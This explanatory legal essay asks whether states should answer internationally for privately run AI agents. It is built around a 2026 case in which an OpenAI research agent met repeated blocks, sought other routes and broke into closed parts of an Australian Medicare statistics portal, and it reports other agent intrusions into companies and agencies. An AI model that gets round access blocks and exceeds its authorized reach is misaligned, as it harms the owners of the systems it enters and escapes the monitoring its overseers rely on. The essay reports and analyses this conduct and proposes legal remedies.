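# Making states internationally responsible for privately deployed autonomous AI agents

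## Private AI agents that cause harm in another country

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, without a person approving each step. Private companies build and run most of the capable ones. An agent on a server in one country can easily reach computers in another, so it may harm a foreign government, or people who have never dealt with the company behind it and whose own authorities cannot inspect that company. No treaty deals specifically with this situation. Since 1967, a treaty has made states responsible to each other for what their private companies do in outer space. Whether states should be similarly responsible for privately run AI agents was a largely hypothetical question until June 2026, when an agent run by the American company OpenAI got into an Australian government website.

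### The Medicare portal breach

Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It also maintains the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on matters such as health spending. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's research team had an internal model research public spending on medicine on the internet. The first public account of the incident that followed is the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the transcript of a briefing Anthony Albanese gave in New York three months later. Albanese told reporters that the agent met repeated blocks, tried other ways to get the information, and so gained unauthorized access to parts of the portal that are closed to the public.

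In late November, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, which gave more details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them as a timeline. It shows that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It puts the portal breach at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Accounts differ on the date because it was still 18 June in the United States. The model was not a public product, and it ran without the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

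OpenAI says it learned of the Medicare breach only in August. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, it began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation activity for similar cases. By 12 August, after searching what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", its security team had recorded the Medicare breach internally. Four weeks later, on 10 September at 2.42 am Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for security tip-offs from the public.

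The email then sat unread for a day and a half. Staff at Services Australia found it in a routine sweep of the inbox on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it the same day to the cyber security center of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, and complained about the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. According to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, OpenAI said it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account. The company conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier.

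Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email, and the government learned of the breach from OpenAI, the company that had caused it. This delay matters legally because a state cannot protest, investigate or make a claim over a harm it does not know about. The government's knowledge depended on OpenAI's decision to review its own records and disclose the breach.

OpenAI apologised on 29 September Australian time, which was 28 September in the United States. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company said the events happened during "internal training and evaluation" and accepted that it had handled its response badly. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, adds that it set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. The four agencies were Services Australia, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian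 health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI did not think the agent's activity at the institute was serious enough to require disclosure, because it looked like ordinary public access. More government sites may have been involved, since Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a news site's account that relies mostly on the Guardian, refers to a later notice from OpenAI about a sixth.

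The agent obtained little from the Medicare portal. According to the company's email, it read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Albanese said at the time that no personal information was thought to be affected and that there was no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network. Smalley and Greig describe the portal as "containing private information", which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's description of a statistics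 site holding non-sensitive data, but they agree that the agents did not access individuals' medical records.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI's reading of its own logs. Services Australia has itself confirmed the facts that make the access an intrusion: the weakness existed, and the agent saw non-public information and wrote files to an internal server. The finding that nothing worse happened is less certain, because Albanese gave it provisionally while the forensic work was under way, and the government has not published the results of its review.

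### What Australia has done since

Albanese announced at the New York briefing that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) would lead a rapid review, that a parliamentary committee on AI would take up the incident, and that the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to bring in the federal police. The Australian Signals Directorate was already helping with a forensic investigation. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review covered incident reporting, the duties of AI firms to notify and cooperate, and whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties do enough to deter similar incidents.

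Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney and apologized again before the parliamentary committee on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not appear. Pearlman (2026) highlights his absence in the headline, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. At the same hearing, Anthropic, a rival American developer, said it had searched its own transcripts and found no unauthorized dealings with Australian government systems.

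On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Some coverage makes them sound firmer than they are. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) has a headline about Australia requiring incident reports, but the recommendation it quotes is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government is also weighing a "failure to prevent" offence, which would punish a company for not stopping something, whether or not the company intended it.

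The largest promise is a new AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a body that would enforce standards on every frontier AI company (a maker of the most advanced models) that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, and notify the government quickly when a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Companies that broke these rules would face financial penalties, though the government has not said how large. Legislation is due in 2027, so these requirements are not yet binding. According to the report, it is unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law.

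These measures concern the company or Australia's own arrangements. Albanese took the complaint to Altman in person, but Australia does not appear to have formally approached the United States government to protest, ask for an investigation or claim compensation. Instead, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026), Albanese urged global standards for the technology two days after the disclosure, as reports came in of agents also interfering with American government sites.

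Australia has political reasons for restraint. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Australian policies that had already angered the Trump administration, including the ban on social media for under-16s and the levies on platforms that carry Australian news. Johanna Weaver, formerly Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the United Nations, thought the country was well placed to lead a campaign for better AI guardrails but left open how the United States would respond. Henry Fraser, a technology lawyer at Queensland University of Technology, doubted that the government was very worried about a backlash. Australia's silence towards Washington is therefore weak evidence about the law, since a government may keep quiet because it sees no legal claim, or because pressing one over some file names and health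 statistics would do it more harm than the breach did.

### Other incidents in 2026

The Australian breach was one of a series of similar incidents, and most of the known victims were American. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a New York-based company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI confirmed the breach five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and has called it the most significant of its incidents. Over the summer its agents also tried unsuccessfully to get into the US Department of Education's website, and copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without their trainers' authorization. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three entities. It has not named them, so outsiders cannot tell which countries they are in. The Straits Times has also carried a Wall Street Journal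 report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

When a company breaks into another company in the same country, that country's courts and police handle it. International law becomes relevant when the harm crosses a border. The Medicare breach, in which the victim was a government, is the clearest such case in the group. Anthropic's three cases might also qualify. If the affected companies are abroad, a foreign state may have been injured through its companies without knowing it has anything to raise with the United States.

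### The terms

A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer runs an agent based on it, whether for customers or inside its own organization. OpenAI was both, but with other agents the two can be different companies in different countries, which makes it harder to say which government should be held responsible. A company's home state is where it is incorporated, has its headquarters or operates. For OpenAI, that is the United States. The injured state, here Australia, is the one that suffers the harm, either directly or through its people and companies.

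International lawyers distinguish responsibility from liability. A state is internationally responsible when it breaches an obligation owed to another state, and it must then stop the breach and make good the harm. International liability is a state's duty to pay for damage, which can arise even if the state has broken no law. For example, if a state launches a satellite lawfully and carefully, and a piece of it later falls on a farmhouse abroad, the state must still pay for the damage.

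The Medicare breach shows why compensation for damage and state responsibility need separate treatment. Australia's known costs are the forensic work, the staff time and the repairs to the portal, so a rule that only compensated damage would yield very little. Australia complained that an outsider had entered a government system without permission and that the company took too long to disclose it. To bring a claim against the United States on those grounds, Australia would have to establish state responsibility by showing that the United States had breached an obligation of its own.

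Attribution is the legal step that treats a person's or company's conduct as the conduct of a state. The conduct of soldiers and police officers is routinely attributed to the state because they belong to it. A private company's conduct normally is not, with exceptions such as when the company acts on a government's instructions. If the agent's intrusion counted as an act of the United States, Australia could complain that the United States itself had entered Australia's systems. Otherwise, Australia has to base its complaint on something the American government did or failed to do.

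That second kind of complaint usually concerns due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others from activities under its control. The duty is judged by the state's effort rather than the result. A government that had seriously tried to control its AI companies' agents could therefore meet the duty even if one escaped and did damage. It might breach the duty if it had made no attempt, despite having reason to expect the harm and some means of preventing it.

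Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. It also requires the appropriate state to authorize and continuously supervise the activities of private bodies. A similar rule for AI would make the home state responsible for its companies' agents and require it to license those agents in some form and supervise them.

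### Why the case is hard

No government ordered the intrusion. A journalist at the New York briefing asked whether a state might be behind it, but nothing in OpenAI's account or the review's official terms of reference suggests that one was. There is no public sign that anyone in the US government knew of the agent's activity before OpenAI did.

Apparently nobody at OpenAI ordered it either, which separates the case from older ones about private hackers. A hacker who breaks into a foreign ministry has chosen to do it, and lawyers can ask who was paying or directing that person. OpenAI's researchers asked for information about medical spending. The company says its models "took actions we did not intend", and Kwon told the committee that the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to". Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told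 Reuters that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". When an agent does the hacking, there is no obvious person to prosecute.

Although no one gave an order, people at OpenAI chose to run a model without its usual safeguards, give it access to the live internet, and rely on monitoring that did not catch the intrusion when it happened. The company says it has since strengthened the safeguards on its research and replaced live internet access in these research environments with stored copies of web pages. It also says its present monitoring would have flagged the activity and alerted staff to investigate. These changes show that precautions were possible by September, but whether a careful company would have taken them in June is more open to argument. Aviv Nahum, co-founder of the security firm Above Security, thinks the incident repeats an old security lesson, that nobody should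 leave the thing they are trying to contain in charge of containing itself. Nahum's firm sells security, but if the point is right, the risk was foreseeable and the fault lies in how OpenAI set up the work.

A state is even further removed from the harm. The American government did not build the model, give it the task or choose its safeguards. Australia would need either a rule that makes the United States responsible for OpenAI's conduct despite this, or proof that the United States should have been regulating this kind of work and was not. The same facts could therefore lead to opposite results under different rules, and the debate over which rule to adopt is mostly about what can reasonably be expected of a government whose companies run thousands or millions of such agents.

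The definition of "deployed" could also rule out the case before these questions arise. People often use the word for a model that its developer has released to customers. In that sense, nobody had deployed the agent in the Medicare breach, which the review's terms of reference describe as a "non-public OpenAI model" on an "internet research task". A rule limited to released products would miss what ABC News described as apparently the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. Deployment therefore has to include a company's use of an agent for its own purposes.

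Deployment need not include every laboratory experiment. Australia was exposed because the agent could act on other people's computers. An agent that works only on stored copies of web pages, as OpenAI says its research agents now do, cannot break into the original sites, so a foreign government would have little reason to care about it. Australia's planned standards avoid having to draw this line by applying to development as well as deployment, but this would put far more of a company's work under the regulator.

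### Three positions

There are three main views on who should be accountable to Australia. The first is that AI agents should have an Article VI rule, under which the home state would be responsible for what its companies' agents do abroad and would have to authorize and supervise them. The second is that states' existing duties to each other, chiefly due diligence, are sufficient, and that a government should be responsible for an agent only when the agent's conduct is attributable to the government or the government itself has failed to take reasonable care. The third is that the company should pay for the harm its agents cause, and governments should make sure that foreign victims can claim compensation from the company and collect it.

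## The case for making states answer directly, as they do in space

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is a natural starting point for arguing that the United States should answer to Australia for OpenAI's agent, because general international law rarely makes a government answer for what a private company does. But space lawyers disagree about what Article VI means, and on one interpretation it has much less effect than its wording suggests.

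### The text

The official text is in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. Under the opening sentence, states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space". This covers the activities of "non-governmental entities", such as companies, as well as those of government agencies. States are also responsible "for assuring that national activities are carried out in conformity with" the rest of the treaty. The treaty does not define a national activity. According to von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, lawyers now generally include both activities carried out from a state's territory and those of its citizens and companies.

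The next sentence covers only private operators, whose activities need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A company must therefore get permission before it starts, and its government must keep watching afterwards. The appropriate state is usually the company's home state, though more than one state can qualify. Dembling and Arons, both NASA lawyers when states negotiated the treaty, thought that this required at least some licensing and some enforcement of government rules (*The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, 1967). In their view, the requirement would prohibit purely private, unregulated space activity even once private spaceflight became commonplace.

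The last sentence prevents governments from shedding their obligations by setting up a joint agency. If states operate in space through an international organization, the organization and those of its members that have joined the treaty share responsibility for complying with it.

### How the two superpowers came to agree

In September 1962 the Soviet delegation submitted a draft declaration on space to a UN committee, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962). Its clause on companies, quoted in Capurso's doctoral thesis *Private Space Activities* (2024), would have reserved all space activity "solely and exclusively" for states. The United States rejected the clause because it wanted its own companies to be able to operate in space. Britain then suggested that states should have equal rights to use space "for themselves and for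 their nationals", within international law. The declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1963 allowed companies to operate in space on condition that states took responsibility for them, authorized them and supervised them.

Delegates turned that declaration into a treaty in 1966. The American draft had no equivalent of Article VI, but Dembling and Arons report that the American delegate readily accepted the Soviet version after one change of wording, from "nongovernmental bodies corporate" to "nongovernmental entities". That ended the debate on the provisions about companies. The treatment of international organizations was much harder to settle, because the Soviet delegation would neither exempt them from responsibility nor let them join the treaty on an equal footing with states.

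Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025) reproduces a passage in which two Soviet jurists, Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov, explain the Soviet reasoning. They wrote that if a country chose to let private companies into space, that was its internal affair. Other governments should be able to deal with the state without having to deal with its businessmen. This describes Australia's problem fairly well, since in 2026 its government had to rely on a company to tell it about the breach.

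Accepting responsibility for private space activities was a small concession for the United States, because federal agencies already authorized and regulated the obvious private operator at the time, the Communications Satellite Corporation, by statute.

### Whether a company's conduct counts as the state's own

A state breaks international law when conduct attributable to it violates one of its obligations. Private conduct is rarely attributable. Capurso gives the example of Dutch hooligans who damaged a Bernini fountain in Rome in 2015. Italy took the matter up with the Dutch ambassador, but the Netherlands had no obligation to pay, since it had neither ordered the vandalism nor endorsed it. (Dutch citizens raised money for the repairs themselves.)

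Most space lawyers think Article VI departs from this rule. On the direct-responsibility reading, a private company's activity in space counts as its home state's activity, so if that activity violates the treaty, the state has violated the treaty, however careful the state was. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, calls this the prevailing interpretation, although he had argued against it in earlier work. The article's wording supports this reading because it makes states responsible for national activities "whether" a government agency "or" a company carries them on, without distinguishing between the two. Bin Cheng, one of the best-known writers on space law, thought the purpose was to ensure that no space activity could escape the treaty.

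Capurso defends a due-diligence reading of the treaty. On this reading, a company's conduct is not attributed to its home state, which is in breach only if it failed to set up a system of authorization and supervision or to use that system with proper care. The duty is still demanding, because setting up the system is an obligation of result, so a state whose companies operate in space without any licensing is in breach whatever its excuse. The system must also be adequate to keep companies within the treaty, judged partly against what other spacefaring states do, and the state must punish companies that break the rules.

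Capurso's main argument is that direct responsibility would make the authorization sentence pointless, since there is no reason to require a state to license and supervise companies if it must answer for them anyway. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a duty to supervise applies before anything has gone wrong. Other states need not wait for an accident to complain about a government that licenses nobody. The same article can therefore make states answer for violations and require them to prevent violations without redundancy.

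He also relies on the negotiations, in which no delegation proposed a special rule of attribution. The delegations argued over whether companies could enter space at all and how to keep them within the law if they did. He describes the record fairly, but the Soviet Union wrote the text, and Zhukov and Kolosov read it as placing responsibility entirely on the state.

The law of the sea gives the due-diligence reading its best support. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states have a "responsibility to ensure" that their companies follow the rules on mining the international seabed. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that this was a duty to make the best possible efforts, which a state could meet even if a company misbehaved. The wording closely resembles "assuring" in Article VI. But Article VI also has separate words making states responsible for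 national activities themselves, and the direct-responsibility reading depends on those words. The seabed provision has no equivalent, so the comparison only helps explain the "assuring" part of Article VI.

Curtis Schmeichel and Steven Bartz go further than Capurso. According to Völkerrechtsblog, they read "national activities" as the activities of the nation, which excludes private ventures unless the ordinary rules attribute them to a state. States would then have to authorize and supervise companies but would not have to ensure that the companies' activities conformed to the treaty. Commercial providers now make 70% of launches, so this reading would leave much of what happens in space outside the treaty.

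The text of Article VI somewhat favours direct responsibility, but no international court has decided the question, and even supporters of direct responsibility hesitate over its results. McDonald (2025), in the thesis *Democracy's Final Frontier*, treats Article VI as a special rule of attribution, but also holds that a state cannot be responsible for private conduct that it could not possibly have prevented. The thesis applies this exception to Swarm Technologies, an American company that had satellites launched from India after US regulators had refused permission. If the exception is applied at all broadly, direct responsibility starts to resemble due diligence.

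### What turns on the choice

In practice, the two standards differ in what the injured state must prove. Under direct responsibility, it must show what the company did and which rule that conduct broke. Under due diligence, it must also show what the government failed to do, and most of the evidence for that will be in the government's own files.

Völkerrechtsblog argues that both approaches to Article VI usually produce the same result. A state cannot lawfully authorize a company to do something the treaty forbids the state to do, and if it fails to notice the company doing it, it can be accused of poor supervision. If an arms manufacturer tested weapons on the Moon, its government would therefore probably be responsible under either approach.

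The gap is likely to be wider for AI agents. A lunar weapons test takes years of preparation and a visible rocket launch, whereas the Medicare intrusion happened overnight and OpenAI itself missed it for weeks. A government could inspect a company conscientiously and still miss such an intrusion. The injured state would then have no claim against that government under a due diligence standard, but it would have one under direct responsibility.

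Attributing a company's conduct to its home state may also let the company help make international law, which grows partly out of what states do. The legal scholar M.J. Durkee calls this "attributed lawmaking", and McDonald considers it undemocratic because companies do not represent a state's citizens. If AI agents routinely collected data from foreign government websites and nobody objected, their home state could acquire a legal position on the practice without having chosen one. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this by stating that attribution applies only to responsibility for breaches.

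### Paying for damage without any breach

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes the launching state liable for damage a space object causes to another state or its people or companies. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so a single satellite can have several launching states. The Liability Convention of 1972 sets out the detailed rules.

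If the damage happens on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, liability is absolute, so the launching state is liable even if it took precautions. The injured state must show only that it suffered damage and that the other state's space object caused it. The launching state can reduce or escape liability only by proving that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, and it loses that defense if its own activity violated international law.

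If the damage happens elsewhere and the victim is another state's space object, or people or property on board, the launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Von der Dunk attributes the difference to the victims' position. People on the ground had no part in a highly dangerous activity, and their governments might lack the technology to find out why a satellite fell, whereas operators whose satellites collide are roughly equals. The convention does not define fault, which is already a problem when the operators are human. In *The International Responsibility of States for AI-enabled Space Activities*, Wedenig examines how AI complicates a concept that lawyers have built around the reasonable person.

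The same distinction would make sense for AI agents. Services Australia was like the people on the ground, because it took no part in OpenAI's research and could not inspect the model. Two banks whose trading agents damaged each other's systems would be more like two satellite operators, and a fault rule would suit them better.

Only states may claim under the convention, so a person or company that suffers damage needs a government to take up the case. This is normally the victim's own government. If it does not claim, the state where the damage occurred may do so, and after that the state where the victim permanently resides. The convention does not cover damage to nationals of the launching state. The claimant does not have to go through the launching state's courts first, but it generally must claim within a year of the damage or of learning about it. If diplomats cannot settle the claim,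 either side can require that a commission decide it, but the decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

The convention covers only death, injury, impaired health and loss of or damage to property. Pedrazzi concludes that its drafters mainly had physical harm in mind. He also finds it strange that neither Article VII nor the convention connects the state that pays for damage with the state responsible under Article VI, which may be a different state.

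### A model rule for AI agents

An Article VI rule for AI could take the following form:

1. **Scope.** The rule covers AI agents that can affect computers, people or property in another state, including agents that a developer runs for its own research or testing.
2. **Responsibility.** Each state is internationally responsible for the agents that its public bodies and its companies run, and must ensure that they comply with clause 4.
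3. **Licensing.** Companies need their home state's permission to run such agents, and the home state must supervise them for as long as they do.
4. **Obligations.** No agent may enter, alter or disable computer systems in another state without permission. Companies must keep records of what their agents do. Once a company or its government learns of a violation, the home state must notify the affected state within 72 hours.
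5. **Payment.** The home state pays for damage that its companies' agents do to people, property, data or computer systems in another state, even if nobody has violated clause 4. This includes the reasonable cost of investigation and repair.
6. **Joint bodies.** If states run agents through an international organization, those states and the organization share responsibility.

Clauses 2, 3 and 6 follow Article VI. Clause 5 follows the Liability Convention but defines damage more widely, because the convention's definition would exclude much of the harm an AI agent can do to a computer system. The 72-hour deadline is arbitrary, but the duty to notify needs some fixed deadline to be effective.

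Clause 4 is easy to leave out, but the rule would achieve little without it, because attributing conduct to a state does not make the conduct wrongful. A state may put a communications satellite into orbit, so it does nothing wrong if its company does the same, even if the satellite ruins a foreign competitor. McDonald points out that responsibility under Article VI depends on the treaty's other provisions. For example, the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and claims to territory, and it requires states to avoid harmful contamination and respect each other's corresponding interests. No AI treaty contains such a list. If governments adopted clauses 2 and 3 alone, Australia would have to find an existing rule that forbids a state from entering another state's statistics website, and states disagree about whether there is one.

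Even a good list will have gaps, so there is a separate duty to pay. Suppose a foreign hospital gives an American company's agent permission to reorganize its patient records, and the agent deletes them by mistake. The agent had permission to access and change the records, so it may not have violated clause 4, but clause 5 would cover the hospital's loss. A state unwilling to accept this much liability could limit clause 5 to victims who, like people under a falling satellite, had no dealings with the company responsible.

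### Applying it to the Medicare breach

If the model rule had been in force in June 2026 and both the United States and Australia had joined it, clause 1 would have covered the agent, since the agent could reach computers abroad and the rule includes internal research. The agent would have violated clause 4 by entering closed parts of the portal and writing a file to the portal's server.

Under direct responsibility, the United States would have been in breach from the moment the agent got in. Australia would not need to show that any American official knew about the agent, or that better supervision would have stopped it. The United States would also have breached the notification duty, because OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the intrusion before it told Australia. The 72-hour limit would have run from when the company knew, so the United States could not excuse the delay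 by showing that its government had been told nothing.

Under a due diligence standard, Australia would have to find a failure by the American government. If the United States had no licensing system for such agents, that would be a breach by itself. If it had one, the question would be whether the system was good enough. A government that licensed experiments on the live internet with the usual safeguards off, and without requiring effective monitoring, would struggle to defend itself. If it had required OpenAI to use stored copies of web pages and OpenAI had secretly ignored the condition, the United States would probably have met its duty, provided that it then punished the company. For the late notification, the question would likewise be whether American law required OpenAI to report quickly and whether anyone enforced that requirement.

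Either way, Australia could insist that the United States put the breach right, which might mean an official apology, a full account of what happened and proof that it could not happen again. Australia's claim for money would be the same on both readings, because it would come under clause 5 and does not depend on a breach. It would also be small, because Australia's costs were modest. If the rule also used the Liability Convention's time limit, Australia would have until about September 2027 to claim.

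### Why a state might want this

An Article VI rule for AI agents has no well-known advocate yet. Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* reports that Verity Harding, then a researcher at DeepMind, presented the treaty as a roadmap for AI, a broader idea than copying one of its articles. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) examines how states and industries share the cost of nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental damage, and what AI could borrow, but proposes no particular institution. The case must therefore draw mainly on arguments that Cheng, von der Dunk and other space lawyers made about spacecraft.

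The main advantage of direct responsibility is that nobody has to prove that the state controlled the company. Under the ordinary exceptions, private conduct counts as the state's own only if the government instructed, directed or endorsed it. This is even harder to show when the conduct is an autonomous agent's, because the company itself may not have intended what the agent did. The due-diligence reading does not attribute the agent's conduct to the state, but the injured state can at least check whether the other state met its licensing duty.

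The injured state would also know whom to ask for payment. A small company can go bankrupt after its agent has wrecked a foreign port's computers, and its owners can start another, but the injured state could still claim against the United States. This works only if someone can trace the agent to a company, or at least to a country, which may be impossible if the agent is built on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The model rule's record-keeping duty would help trace agents run by licensed companies, but not those run by anonymous ones.

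Making states answer directly also gives them a reason to regulate, because a government that expects to pay for its companies' accidents will want to prevent them. Von der Dunk notes that launching states have a strong incentive to require operators to reimburse them, and American space law does this, within limits, through compulsory liability cover. An AI license could likewise require a company to carry insurance and repay whatever the government had to pay abroad. Tran questions the use of public money to underwrite a private technology that does not clearly serve the public. These license conditions would partly meet that objection, since the taxpayer would pay only what the company and its insurer could not. In a catastrophe that could be most of the bill, but otherwise it would fall on foreigners who never agreed to the risk.

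Capurso argues that direct responsibility weakens the incentive to supervise companies, because a state that must answer for them however well it supervises them has little reason to spend money on supervision. Under due diligence, a good licensing system at least protects the state from responsibility. But if supervision prevents breaches, a state that answers for every breach avoids responsibility for each one it prevents, even after its efforts exceed what a court would call reasonable. A state held only to due diligence has no legal reason to go past that point. Visibly rewarding governments for building a regulator may still help in practice, since many of them would be starting from nothing. The model rule could do this while keeping direct responsibility, for example by capping what a state pays under clause 5 if it can show that it supervised the company properly.

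Finally, the reasons for making states absolutely liable for damage on the ground also apply fairly strongly to AI. If Australia had to prove what had gone wrong inside OpenAI, it would need evidence held by the other side.

### Space had few actors and two superpowers willing to agree

Space was an unusually easy case for this kind of rule. Von der Dunk explains that the rule's drafters assumed that only a few states would have the technology, and that a government would understand the work better than any company it supervised. He now doubts the second assumption even for space, because private American operators can hire so many of the best people. A proposal to apply the rule to AI could not rely on either assumption.

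The numbers are also very different. Capurso counts almost 300 rocket launches in 2024 and about 11,200 satellites in 2025. Officials can examine launches one at a time, but not AI agents, which a company may start by the thousand and shut down the same afternoon. A state could instead license the company and its safeguards without reviewing each agent, and for the most capable models it would deal with a fairly small number of developers. Licensing would be much less effective against people running open-weight models on their own machines. The model rule would still make a state responsible for what its companies did with those models, which gives states a good reason to refuse to sign it.

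The political obstacles are harder to overcome. In the 1960s the United States accepted responsibility in exchange for the Soviet Union dropping its demand to keep companies out of space. No superpower is now threatening to reserve AI agents for governments, so no similar concession is available. The space industry was also tiny in 1967, and the United States was promising to answer mostly for future activities. Today it would have to take responsibility for a very large industry that already runs agents all over the world.

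A state that accepted direct responsibility could get the same promise from other states in return. Most of the known victims in 2026 were American, but so were the companies whose agents were involved, so the rule would have gained the United States almost nothing. That would change if foreign companies' agents began breaking into American systems on a similar scale. A government that expected to be injured about as often as it was responsible would have much less reason to fear direct responsibility.

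An AI rule would need the states where the main developers are based, above all the United States and China. A treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it, so an agreement between Australia and France would give neither of them a claim over an agent from California. The Outer Space Treaty could not enter into force until the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had all ratified it. A smaller group of states could still start without the superpowers by binding themselves and setting up the licensing, which might be a useful trial.

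Governments would accept a due diligence standard more readily than direct responsibility. Due diligence is a duty of effort, familiar from other fields, while direct responsibility would make them answer for conduct they may have forbidden. Negotiators might well end up with wording that supports both readings, as they did in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. That would get the treaty signed, but the next injured state would have to argue about what it meant.

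### AI agents in orbit

Article VI already applies to some uses of AI. Private satellite operators use AI to avoid collisions and to bring satellites out of orbit, and these are plainly activities in outer space. McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* takes the view that the operator's home state is directly responsible for these activities, whether or not the state controlled them.

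It is less clear whether Article VI covers an agent that runs on a computer in orbit and does ordinary office work for a customer on Earth. The answer depends largely on what "in outer space" means. McDonald prefers a narrow meaning, which covers activities that take place in space or make it accessible, explorable or usable, over a wide one that includes activities on Earth aimed at space, such as radio astronomy. Even the narrow meaning would seem to cover operating a data center in orbit, but it is less certain that it covers everything a customer's agent does from there. The satellite's owner, the company renting the computer and the person giving the agent its task could be in three different countries, and only the owner is clearly carrying on a space activity. An agent on the ground that only sends its traffic through a satellite should fall outside Article VI, because otherwise many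 ordinary internet users would need a space license.

If the orbiting agent does fall under Article VI, the question remains which obligation it has violated. The treaty doesn't mention computer intrusions, but it requires states to conduct their space activities in accordance with international law generally. If international law forbids a state to break into another's government website, a company's agent doing so from orbit could make its home state responsible, even though that state had no part in the intrusion. The same agent on the ground would leave Australia with only the ordinary rules on attribution and due diligence. There is no good reason for the result to depend on where the server is.

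Compensation for damage would be even less certain. Suppose an agent on board a satellite deleted files on Earth. The satellite is a space object, but Pedrazzi regards it as an open question whether the Liability Convention covers harm that a space object causes other than by physical impact, for instance through radio waves. The causal link must also be reasonably direct. A court hearing a claim for deleted files would have to decide both points, as well as whether data counts as property.

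Several space lawyers doubt that the existing treaties can cope with AI. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, argues for updating the Liability Convention because its rules are hard to apply to autonomous spacecraft. *State Responsibility for AI-enabled Space Activities* (2025) favors a shift towards general international law because it is better suited to advanced AI. Von der Dunk thinks that terms such as "national activities" and "launching State" may stop working once machines make more of the decisions. These are reasons to be careful about copying the text of the 1967 treaty, but they are a weaker objection to its central idea, because a state can answer for its company whether a person or a machine made the decision. However, an AI rule should apply according to what an agent can reach, wherever its computer is.

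## The case that states' existing duties are enough

Until states agree on a treaty about AI agents, a dispute like the one between Australia and the United States falls under general international law, which binds every state whether or not it has signed anything. Defenders of this law accept that it does not make the United States responsible for everything OpenAI does. They argue that governments must already take reasonable care over dangerous private activities on their territory, and that running AI agents can be such an activity.

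### When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

Lawyers usually start with the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats them as the authoritative codification of the subject.

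Article 5 covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security company that runs a prison. The state is responsible for how the company treats prisoners, but not for how it deals with its office suppliers. OpenAI was doing its own research when its agent entered the Medicare portal. Nothing suggests that American law had given OpenAI a public function, and governments are not the only ones who collect figures on medical spending.

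Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, set a strict test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets. The court held that the contras' abuses were still not American acts, because the United States did not have "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the court applied the same test to the massacre at Srebrenica. It required instructions or control for each operation in which violations occurred, and general influence over the group was not enough.

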